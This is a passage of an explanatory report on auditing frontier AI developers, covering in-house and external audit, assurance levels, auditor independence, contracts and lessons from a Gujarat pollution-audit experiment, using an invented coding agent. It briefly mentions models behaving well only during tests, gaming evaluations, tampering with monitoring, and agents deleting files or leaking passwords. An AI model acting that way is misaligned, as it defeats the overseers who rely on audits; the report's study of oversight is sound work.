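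The last question is who must be convinced. Engineers deciding whether to fix a bug will believe their own tests. A board needs assurance from someone who doesn't report to the managers it oversees, and a customer usually needs it from someone outside the company. Checking a claim that only engineers will use is probably not worth any of the external auditor's time.

### The five stages of an in-house audit

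The 2020 framework by Raji and colleagues divides an audit into five stages and specifies which documents the auditors write, which the product team supplies and which they produce together. The paper illustrates the framework with two invented products: a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

In the first stage, scoping, the auditors clarify what the product is for, look at similar products and ask whom it might harm. The worst outcome for the photo booth may be an unhappy customer, while a bad screening tool could separate a family or leave a child in danger. The auditors also write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, and the product team supplies the product's requirements and the principles it has promised to follow. Raji and colleagues consider it essential to include independent experts and people from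 marginalised groups in the ethical review, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.

In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built what and which controls already exist. They interview engineers, draw a map of the system and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a methodical list of the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. They don't test the product yet. For the smile detector, they might notice that it could exclude autistic people and people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common.

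The auditors then collect documents, or "artifacts", and use a checklist to see what is missing. Two of the main artifacts are a model card, which describes a model's performance and purpose, and a datasheet, which describes the data. The datasheet for the smile detector shows that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. If a document doesn't exist, the auditors can write it themselves or require the product team to do so. External auditors should be careful about writing it themselves, because they would later have to judge their own account of the system.

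Most of the auditors' hands-on work is testing. They choose tests, including red-teaming, based on the risks they identified during mapping. They then rank each risk by combining its likelihood and severity. If mapping misses a risk, no one will design a test for it.

Finally, in the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the original principles and work with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. The photo booth company might retrain the detector on more varied faces or ask customers to opt in. The company behind the screening tool might cancel it. The auditors also compile a history of the main design decisions and write a summary report.

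Raji and colleagues wrote the framework for in-house teams but meant its documents to help outside auditors too. An outside auditor can usefully join at the scoping stage, when the two sides can still add claims to the list. It can also run its own tests and judge the results. Mapping is harder to share because it depends on interviews and internal records, although an embedded evaluator could take part. The outside auditor should comment on the plan for fixing problems but not help write it, or it will have a stake in the plan's success when it returns.

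The framework's main weakness is that it assumes fairly orderly development. The paper proposing it acknowledges that AI teams work quickly and in repeated cycles, and often don't write down their requirements. The coding agent's builders might change it several times between mapping and testing, so the auditors would have to repeat parts of earlier stages.

### What internal audit adds

A developer's model-governance team could carry out all five stages, but the board would still have to rely on that team's account of its own rules and monitoring. Schuett argues that frontier developers therefore need an internal audit function, and he gives three main reasons.

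His most convincing reason is that risk management can appear sound and still fail. Developers may never run certain tests. Test results may not predict how a model behaves in the real world, and researchers who want to release a model may play down bad results. A model might also learn to behave well only during tests. Internal auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also check whether the company follows its safety policy, since the people involved have a strong reason to judge safeguards adequate if the policy would otherwise require a costly pause.

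Schuett also argues that internal audit would keep the board better informed and give worried staff someone to tell. Executives can tell the board how large a risk is, while the head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust their estimate. As a cautionary example, Schuett cites OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 after members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed. An engineer with evidence of danger could take it to internal audit without going through a manager or sending secrets outside the company.

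External auditors could inform the board instead, but Schuett argued in 2022 that they might lack context, that companies might not share secrets with them, and that an external audit usually describes a company at one moment. This argument is weaker now that some evaluators are embedded in companies, where they stay longer and see more. But their access depends on an agreement with the company, and they may leave when that agreement ends, so a developer still needs someone to check that it makes the fixes it promised.

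Schuett also accepts that internal audit could delay a release by weeks or months. He argues that a rushed release can cost more, and notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This is a weak example, since internal auditors don't normally check the answers in a demonstration. He raises a more serious concern that few people know both AI and internal auditing, and suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

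### Staffing, timing and access for internal audit

Gomez and colleagues address how to set up an internal audit function, which Schuett left open. A developer has to decide what internal audit covers, who does it, how often, and what they may see. Gomez and colleagues find that covering the model, system and governance levels together gives the most durable assurance but also costs the most.

An in-house team knows the company, can follow up on fixes for years and works within the company's existing security. But outsiders may not trust it, and if its members come from the safety team, they may audit controls they recently designed. With co-sourcing, an in-house head of internal audit keeps control of the plan and brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. This adds skill and some credibility, though the two groups may duplicate work or disagree about who owns a finding.

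A fully outsourced audit function is quick to set up and comes with established methods, but the company has to share the most sensitive information with outsiders, who know less about how it works and may also want to sell it consulting. The choice need not be permanent. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

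Gomez and colleagues think that an in-house head of internal audit who can bring in specialists gives frontier developers the most flexibility. That seems right for a company with dangerous secrets and fast-changing products. The company still needs an external auditor, because a firm that does outsourced or co-sourced internal audit works from the company's own audit plan.

The line between co-sourcing and external audit can be hard to see. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as an example of co-sourcing, but Brundage and colleagues count it as an external audit. "External audit" fits better because METR reached its own conclusion.

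Organizations usually audit high-risk areas every year and low-risk areas every two or three years. This schedule suits governance audits, but a yearly audit of a model may be useless within months. Gomez and colleagues recommend more frequent audits for the riskiest areas, particularly after an incident, and automatic checks where possible. The automatic checks then need auditing too. Internal audit can review an unexpected problem in six to eight weeks, but such a rapid review gives only limited assurance, meaning a weaker conclusion based on less evidence.

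An audit plan can go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done most of the work. An internal audit team that had set its priorities in the summer would have needed to change them. Revising a plan takes much less work than carrying out another audit, and Gomez and colleagues think frontier developers should revise theirs periodically during the year.

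Internal auditors should in principle be able to see everything they need. Gomez and colleagues divide this information into four kinds: structural (such as organisation charts and board minutes), procedural (how controls should work), operational (what staff actually do) and technical (such as logs and model weights). If auditors can see only charts and procedures, they can judge a control's design but not whether it works. Most structural information carries little security risk, so a developer has little excuse for withholding it.

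### How deep the external audit goes

The developer and the external auditor also have to agree on how much confidence the audit should provide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the scope or methods of outside assessments. In the most detailed proposal, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security failures, and harms that emerge from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. They leave out broader changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

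For each risk, the auditor would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a company with a safe product may still be managing its other models unsafely.

One proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means that the auditor is more confident in its conclusion, which could still be that the company is unsafe. The costs are the proposal's own estimates and are very uncertain.

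| Level | Time and cost | What the company must provide | What the auditor must do | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several versions, with safety filters on and off; written statements; some internal documents | Run private tests and limited red-teaming; interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
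| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to models' inner workings; samples of logs; safety documents; records of incidents and decisions; interviews across the company | Repeat a sample of in-house tests; red-team extensively; check that the audited model is the one in use | Problems in areas it didn't sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Monitor continuously; review major decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
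| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; access to sites at short notice | Use several independent teams; verify hardware; inspect without warning | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be practical by mid-year with enough investment. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but were unsure about both. AAL-4, the highest level, draws on arms control, and governments might one day want it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

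The higher levels also require much more from the in-house side. An external auditor can't verify how a company used its computing power last year without reliable records. A developer that wants an AAL-3 audit in two years should start keeping the necessary logs now, and its internal audit team could check that they are complete.

The auditor in the hypothetical coding agent example has eight weeks, which is enough for AAL-1. It can borrow a method from AAL-2, such as repeating some of the in-house tests, but it won't have time to examine the whole company. The customer should read the report as evidence about the versions of the agent that the auditor tested. The developer would be overstating the auditor's work if it advertised the report as proof that the company was safe.

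Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is too weak a basis for public trust, even when it is separate from the product teams. Schuett might not disagree, since he presents internal and external audit as complements. They differ mainly in whom they want to convince, which is mostly the board for Schuett and mostly customers, investors, insurers and governments for Brundage and colleagues.

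### Does overlap waste experts or catch errors?

Suppose the coding agent's in-house team has already tested whether it deletes files without asking. Should the external auditor test the same thing?

There is a good case against having outside auditors repeat all of the in-house team's work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes outside evaluations as costly, technically complex and often dependent on privileged access. In the illustrative audit plan by Gomez and colleagues, a single review of how a company tests for hacking ability takes 100 days of work. One person has only 40 working days in eight weeks, so finishing that review in eight weeks would take three people. At ten minutes each, rereading the invented developer's 5,000 transcripts would take one person about 21 weeks.

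Overlap also takes time from the company's own experts, who answer the same questions twice when they could be fixing the agent. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue", in which a board receives so many uncoordinated reports that extra checking stops helping. In its standards, the IIA tells heads of internal audit to coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work, partly to reduce duplication.

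The argument for having in-house and outside auditors cover some of the same work is that every auditor misses things. In his 2022 paper, Schuett argues that companies should err towards too much coverage when the possible harm is catastrophic, because a gap would be far worse than some wasted work. He presents this as a plausible argument and had no public data on how often gaps cause AI incidents.

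Much depends on whether the two sides are likely to miss the same things. The chance that a flaw gets past both is

*chance both miss it = chance in-house tests miss it × chance the auditor misses it, given that in-house tests did*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the in-house tests miss 20% of serious flaws and the auditor's tests would also miss 20%. If the flaws missed by one set of tests are unrelated to those missed by the other, 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the flaws get past both. But if the auditor reuses the in-house team's test inputs, it might miss 90% of the flaws that the team missed. Then 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, get past both, and the developer has paid for a second round of testing that caught only another 2% of the flaws.

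So overlap is worthwhile when a mistake would do severe or irreversible harm and the second group uses a different method. For the coding agent, the auditor should write its own tests for file deletion and password leaks. It should not rerun the whole in-house test suite, but it may need to repeat a small sample to decide how far to rely on the rest. When a mistake would be easy to fix, the argument about waste is stronger, and one competent check is enough.

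### Assigning the work on the coding agent

The table below assigns ten tasks for the invented coding agent. Only the first and eighth go to joint teams, because joint work takes time from both sides and can leave it unclear who is responsible.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the list of claims and the audit criteria | Joint team of model-governance staff and the external auditor | Staff know the controls; the auditor can add risks they overlooked |
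| Run the standard tests on every new build | Builders | Results go stale with each build, and only the builders can keep up |
| Record which build produced each of the 5,000 transcripts | Model-governance team | It has the records, and an outsider could spend weeks reconstructing them |
| Regrade a sample of the transcripts | External auditor | The in-house team would be marking its own grading |
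| Look for new ways to make the agent delete files or leak passwords | External auditor, with its own private tests | The harm is severe, customers need convincing, and staff may share blind spots |
| Judge whether the release check covers the right failures | Internal audit, with an outside security specialist | The model-governance team designed the check, and internal audit may lack the technical skill |
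| Examine the protection of the model weights | Internal audit, with a vetted specialist on site | The evidence is too secret to share widely |
| Test a preview version that has wider access to customers' systems | Joint team of builders and the external auditor | Builders must set it up safely; the auditor should choose the tests and see the raw results |
| Find out whether anyone would really stop a bad release | External auditor | Managers can put pressure on staff, and customers need an outside answer |
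| Confirm in week ten that the build going on sale is the one the auditor tested | Internal audit | The external auditor has already reported, and the builders would be vouching for their own release |

The week-ten check is easy to forget. The auditor reports after eight weeks, so the builders have two more weeks to change the agent. A change that fixes a problem the auditor found could introduce a new one. If the final build differs from the audited one in any way that matters, the builders need to rerun their tests, and the auditor may need to look again before anyone uses its conclusion to sell the product.

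Some of these choices are debatable. An internal audit team might be better than an outsider at finding out whether anyone would stop a release, because it knows whom to ask and staff may already trust it. A strong internal audit team could reasonably do the first interviews and let the external auditor choose some people to interview again. A small developer with no internal audit team would need to give those tasks to outside specialists who report to the board.

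### How risks fall between the two sides

Even a careful division of work can leave gaps, and Schuett lists several causes. Sometimes nobody is responsible for a risk, and sometimes two teams each assume the other has dealt with it. A team may also accept responsibility without the skill, information or time to do the job.

In the invented example, the in-house team might list "password leaks" and test whether the agent ever shows a password to the wrong user. The external auditor assumes from the heading that the team has covered all leaks, and spends its time on file deletion. The in-house team expects the auditor's red-teamers to check public code repositories. As a result, neither side tests whether the agent publishes passwords in its code, even though both do competent work.

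Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an audit can be right about what it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. The auditor may examine the best-known product and miss a riskier one, such as the preview version of the coding agent. The company may change a filter or give the agent a new tool after the test. Parts that are safe on their own may be dangerous together, for example when an agent that can read passwords gains permission to publish code. Or the company may protect its public product well but its model weights poorly.

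Each of these gaps can grow when people divide the work. If the builders test the model and the auditor tests the finished product, each may assume the other has checked what happens when the agent connects to a customer's tools. Brundage and colleagues would make a lead auditor responsible for coordinating any specialists and ensuring sufficient coverage within the agreed scope. That helps coordinate the outside auditors, but the lead auditor can't know about an internal system that nobody has mentioned.

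Schuett suggests that groups checking a developer should use the same terms and descriptions of risks, and share their test methods and results. For the coding agent, the two sides should split "password leaks" into several claims and list who will check each one, which version they will test and how. They should review the list together before testing starts and again when the builders change the agent. If nobody has time to check a claim, the two sides should leave the name blank so that the board can see the gap and decide whether to delay the release.

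## Appointing the outside auditor and protecting its independence

Before an external auditor can help draw up the list of claims, somebody must appoint it, check it for conflicts of interest and agree a contract with it. These early steps affect what the audit can find. A developer that picks its own auditor, sets the fee and writes the scope may get a lenient report even if it never asks anyone to lie.

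In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that developers and evaluators of frontier AI generally negotiated each contract separately and kept the terms confidential. Sometimes the public did not learn who the evaluator was. Evaluators also need the developer's cooperation to test its next model, which gives them a reason to avoid offending it.

### Who chooses the auditor

The team being audited should not choose its auditor. If the model-governance team at the invented developer chose, it might prefer a firm that planned to reread its 5,000 transcripts over one that planned to attack the coding agent. It might even sincerely believe that the first firm was better value.

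A board committee of directors who don't manage the company has less to lose from a bad audit finding than managers do. For companies listed in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the board's audit committee responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the financial auditor. The White House accord already has auditors report to an independent board committee, so that committee could reasonably appoint them too.

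The directors on the committee may know little about AI, so internal audit can run the search for them and the model-governance team can explain the system to candidates. But the committee should interview the finalists without either team in the room and record why it chose the winner.

The developer should also start looking for an auditor early. If it waits until the coding agent is ready, conflict checks will take time away from testing. It would do better to approve two or three firms in advance and agree on most of the contract with each.

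Competing labs could also serve as auditors, though this would be unusual. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Other labs have the expertise, but they would benefit if a rival got a bad report, and from seeing its confidential work.

### Checking for conflicts of interest

The committee should ask each candidate in writing about shares in the developer, other income from it, past work for it, and close personal ties to its staff and directors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and have everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They would not exclude all shareholders, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, and excluding them might leave too few auditors.

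They take a similar approach to people who have recently left a developer. Other professions use a cooling-off period, during which someone who becomes an auditor can't work on audits of their old employer. If a long period would rule out too many experts, a former employee could do one narrow technical task under a lead auditor who has no such history with the developer. That arrangement could let the lead auditor act as a front for a subcontractor who does all the work, which is one reason to have the lead auditor sign the findings personally.

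An auditor can also depend too heavily on one client. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord would exceed both limits, because even if all six paid the same, each would supply about 17% of its income. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, though auditors could also take clients outside frontier AI. If the coding agent's auditor charged $450,000, the middle of the range for an AAL-1 audit, it would need total annual fees of $4.5 million to keep the developer's share at 10%.

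### The rule that followed Enron

It is a problem if an auditor has to judge work it previously did for the developer. US law has a strict rule about this for financial auditors because of the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also done internal audit work for the company. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services.

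The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a listed company's financial auditor from also running its internal audit. The financial auditor has to assess the company's controls, which include internal audit, so a firm that did both jobs would be assessing its own work. It would also have a second source of income to lose if it upset the client. The ban covers internal audit work on accounting controls, financial systems and financial statements, so the firm can still do some work on other subjects.

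That rule doesn't cover AI safety audits, so a firm could run internal audit for the invented developer, help design the release check, and then sell a supposedly independent opinion on whether the check works.

AI developers could copy a rule from the EU's Digital Services Act. A firm can't audit a platform if it has sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months after the audit. The Act also forbids audit fees that depend on the result and limits a firm to auditing the same platform for ten years in a row.

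Many firms in the AI market sell both advice and assurance. EY offers consulting and audits, and a risk consulting partner co-wrote its guidance for directors, *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). AARC-360 describes its services as "assurance and advisory" in a press release, *AARC 360 Earns ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification Body Status*. Selling both becomes a conflict when the same client buys advice on a control and an audit of that control, so the committee needs a list of everything the candidate has sold to the developer.

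### Ties to AI companies and to effective altruism

Some of the best-qualified evaluators have personal ties to the companies they assess. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

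Curi gives two examples of ties to companies. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left the company to work at METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

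These replies answer part of the criticism. Refusing the labs' money removes the worry about fees, but METR still needs their permission to see confidential systems. Conflicts are common because the field is small, but they can still do harm. If investigators disclosed conflicts before the work started, and again when their circumstances changed, a board committee could replace one investigator without losing the whole organisation.

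A shared philosophy is harder to write a rule about. An evaluator may find danger too readily because they expect AI to be dangerous, or overlook it because they want repeat business. A committee that excluded everyone with strong views on AI risk would lose many of the people who have studied it most. For the most disputed claims, it makes more sense to have auditors publish their methods and to hire a second evaluator with a different background.

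### Checking competence

An independent auditor can still be incompetent. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini made an early attempt to map the field of algorithmic auditing. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was relevant to it, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, and a formal way to evaluate auditors and perhaps accredit them.

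Four years later, the White House accord asks for outside assessment without any such system. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Another commercial auditor adds in Federal News Network that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

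Both have a commercial interest in such rules. Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits. Anyone can check that the accord lacks these definitions, so this interest is a reason for caution about the remedy more than about the criticism. A rule requiring formal accreditation would help firms that already have it and might exclude a small non-profit that is better at finding dangerous behaviour.

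One kind of accreditation already exists for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these firms, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on older ISO rules that bar the firms from consulting on management systems. Those rules also bar them from certifying a system within two years of internally auditing it, a restriction similar to the one adopted after Enron.

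An accreditation body then checks whether a firm meets the requirements. In the United States, this is usually the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). According to Sensiba, an audit firm that ANAB has accredited, ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO 42001 in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Accreditation under 42006 is useful evidence that a firm can audit how a company manages AI, but weak evidence that it can carry out technical attacks, such as making a coding agent leak passwords.

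AIUC-1, a standard from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), is aimed more directly at AI agents. AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) recently announced an offering that combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reviews a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Technical testers retest the agent every quarter.

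Desai calls the offering promising but warns that better methods can't guarantee credible results. Her firm, Schellman, describes itself as the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor, so it could gain if the offering succeeds. AIUC also accredits the auditors who use its standard, whereas ISO leaves accreditation to other bodies. Quarterly tests are an improvement on yearly ones.

The committee cannot tell from any certificate whether a team suits a particular audit. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals have more experience with controls and evidence. A lead auditor may bring in specialists to fill gaps, so the committee should ask who will do the work as well as which firm will sign the report.

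It should also ask how they will do it. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations fail to measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary. Both matter for a coding agent. A candidate with no plan for measuring them is probably the wrong choice, even if it is accredited.

### The fee and the contract

The developer should fix the fee in advance, make it high enough to cover the work, and pay it whatever the auditor finds. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, includes independence from results in its AEF-1 standard and requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on a client. Even with a fixed fee, the auditor may still favour the developer in the hope of another contract next year.

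Some evidence from finance suggests that this hope matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

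The contract can protect the auditor from some of this pressure. The table applies seven clauses to the invented coding agent.

| Clause | What it should settle | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | Which builds, tools and internal systems the auditor will examine, what it will leave out, and how it can widen the scope | The auditor tests the public agent, and customers assume that the riskier preview version passed too |
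| Criteria | The written requirements, fixed before testing starts | The developer sees three deleted files in 1,000 runs and then decides that three is acceptable |
| Access | What the developer must provide, by what date, and what follows if it refuses | Key records arrive in week seven, too late for the auditor to use them |
| Freedom to report | The auditor's right to publish its conclusion, and any refusal of access, without the developer's approval | The public sees only the favourable audits |
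| Limits on redaction | The permitted reasons for removing text, and a duty to mark each removal | The developer calls an embarrassing paragraph confidential and deletes it |
| Termination | The permitted reasons for ending the contract, payment for work done, and the auditor's right to explain what happened | The developer reads a bad draft, dismisses the auditor and hires another |
| Protection from retaliation | No lawsuit, lost fee or loss of agreed access because of an honest finding, and protection for staff who help | The auditor softens its report to keep access to the next model, and staff stay silent |

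Developers have some legitimate secrets, so an auditor's freedom to report can't be unlimited. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require frontier developers to hire independent evaluators. The evaluators would have to protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture, but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. This freedom matters even more for embedded evaluators, who see more that a company might want to hide.

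Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer could redact trade secrets, details that would endanger security or public safety, and anything the law requires it to withhold from its risk report. The evaluator would read the full report and say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. This is particularly useful because readers would know whether the missing text changed the conclusion without having to see it.

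If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should treat the refusal as evidence against the developer's claim, which is called drawing an adverse inference. They also want developers to promise not to read, keep or train on an auditor's tests without consent. Otherwise the coding agent could learn to pass the test for password leaks without becoming less likely to leak passwords.

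Retaliation is the hardest problem to solve by contract, because a developer can honour every clause and still not hire the auditor again. A contract covering several releases would delay that threat, and the board committee could publish its reasons whenever it changed auditors. Standard terms across the industry would help more, because an auditor that asked for them wouldn't look unusually difficult. OpenAI has published excerpts from its pre-release testing agreements, and the AI Evaluator Forum has recommended a baseline for such contracts.

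### The Gujarat experiment

Even with good contract terms, the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The best evidence on changing that arrangement comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits that Duflo and colleagues ran with the state pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

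Everyone involved nevertheless thought the audits were unreliable. Factories said they could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. The average reported price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated 40,000 rupees that a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half to stay under the old system as a control group and put the others under new rules:

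1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Independent engineers returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings. These "back-checks" typically took place about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more. The best half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter received 35,000.

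For each pollutant, the researchers measured accuracy as

*reporting gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings*

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. A gap of zero means the auditor and the engineers agreed, and a negative gap means the auditor reported too little pollution. To compare the two systems fairly, the researchers also sent engineers to some control factories near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors.

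Under the old system, the average gap was −0.30. Auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often placing them just below it. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80% and removed nearly 70% of the average gap. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

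The factories' average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, a 28% cut according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The researchers attribute this to the regulator mostly keeping its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit.

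The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the rules work best together, because auditors given only a higher fee could just keep the extra money, and auditors subject only to back-checks would still compete to please factories.

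### How far the results apply to AI

AI auditors face the same basic conflict of interest, which Duflo and colleagues believe exists in every third-party audit market. But they caution that their results may not hold in other industries. The 80% improvement should not be taken as a forecast for AI, because the auditors in Gujarat appear to have been making up readings at the start. There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results. A narrow scope or a gently worded conclusion seem more likely problems, and repeating the measurements can't detect either.

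Back-checks would work for some parts of an AI audit. Suppose the external auditor reports that the coding agent deleted files without asking in 3 of 1,000 runs. A second evaluator could repeat a random 20% of the auditor's tests on the same build and see whether the rate was similar. A judgement that managers would stop a dangerous release would be much harder to back-check, since two careful auditors might interview the same people and disagree.

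Random assignment is also harder when auditors are scarce. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and they did fairly standard work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI. A random draw from all of them could assign a specialist in biological weapons to audit a coding agent. A draw among qualified firms without conflicts would avoid this, though there may sometimes be only one.

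Penalties also matter, because a developer that faces no consequences could receive an honest report and carry on as before. The worst polluters in Gujarat had good reason to fear an honest report, but the White House accord has no enforcement mechanism. More accurate AI audits might still change what customers buy or what a board approves.

Gujarat already required auditors to be certified and limited their workload and their years with one client, similar to much of what people now propose for AI auditors. Perhaps the most useful lesson for AI is that these safeguards failed when nobody checked the auditors' work. Accrediting AI auditors without back-checks could easily fail in the same way.

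Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, then waited until 2015 for a court's permission. It introduced random assignment and fixed fees, but by 2019 it had not started on-site back-checks. Regulators in the states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but changed nothing. The experiment can't show how well random assignment and fixed fees work without back-checks.

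### Other ways to choose and pay

Brundage and colleagues want the AI industry to move away from having audited companies pay their auditors directly, but they recommend research into alternatives rather than a particular replacement. The main options have different weaknesses.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses and pays | Quick to arrange, and the company can pick a suitable specialist | The auditor may be lenient to win the next contract |
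| The company chooses and a pooled fund pays | The auditor's fee no longer comes from one client | The company can still pick the most lenient auditor |
| A third party assigns the auditor and the company pays a fixed fee, as in Gujarat since 2015 | The company can't shop for leniency or a low price | The assigned auditor may lack the right skills, and someone must still check its work |
| A third party assigns the auditor and a pooled fund pays | The company controls neither the choice nor the fee | Someone has to run the fund, set fees and resist political pressure |
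| An insurer chooses and pays | The insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk it covers | It has little reason to investigate harms that its policy excludes |
| Donors pay and the company agrees to cooperate | The auditor doesn't need the company's money | It still needs the company's permission, and critics may distrust the donors |

Brundage and colleagues think having insurers or regulators pay the auditor deserves particular attention. Two of their co-authors work at AIUC, which could benefit if insurers took on this role. The argument for insurers is still reasonable for ordinary losses, such as a coding agent that wipes a customer's database. It is weaker for a catastrophe that costs more than any policy would pay.

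Anthropic's framework combines several of these options. It warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company seeks the evaluator that will ask the least and judge most generously. Government agencies could rate evaluators against published criteria, such as how rigorously they explain their reasoning in public. They could then randomly assign highly rated evaluators to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. Governments could also license evaluators and arrange pooled funding, and might eventually do the evaluations themselves.

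Notably, a company facing such audits proposed this, but the proposed measures are weaker than the warning. The developer would still hire its own evaluator by default, and the framework offers random assignment only as an option for agencies. Rating evaluators is also difficult, because one that does its best work on confidential systems can show less of its reasoning in public. An agency could address this by reading the full reports and having another evaluator repeat some of the tests.

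The proposal is stronger on enforcement. A government agency could act against a developer, for example by seeking a fine or a ban on new releases, if the developer's evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. Developers would then have a reason to avoid lenient evaluators, even though they would still choose their own.

The invented developer can't wait for any of this, but it could copy parts of the Gujarat experiment for its own audit. The board committee could shortlist three qualified firms without conflicts and draw one at random. It could place the whole fee with a neutral third party, who would release it on fixed dates whatever the auditor finds. It could also pay one of the other two firms to repeat a sample of the auditor's tests, without telling the auditor which ones.

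## Giving outside auditors access to systems, records and staff

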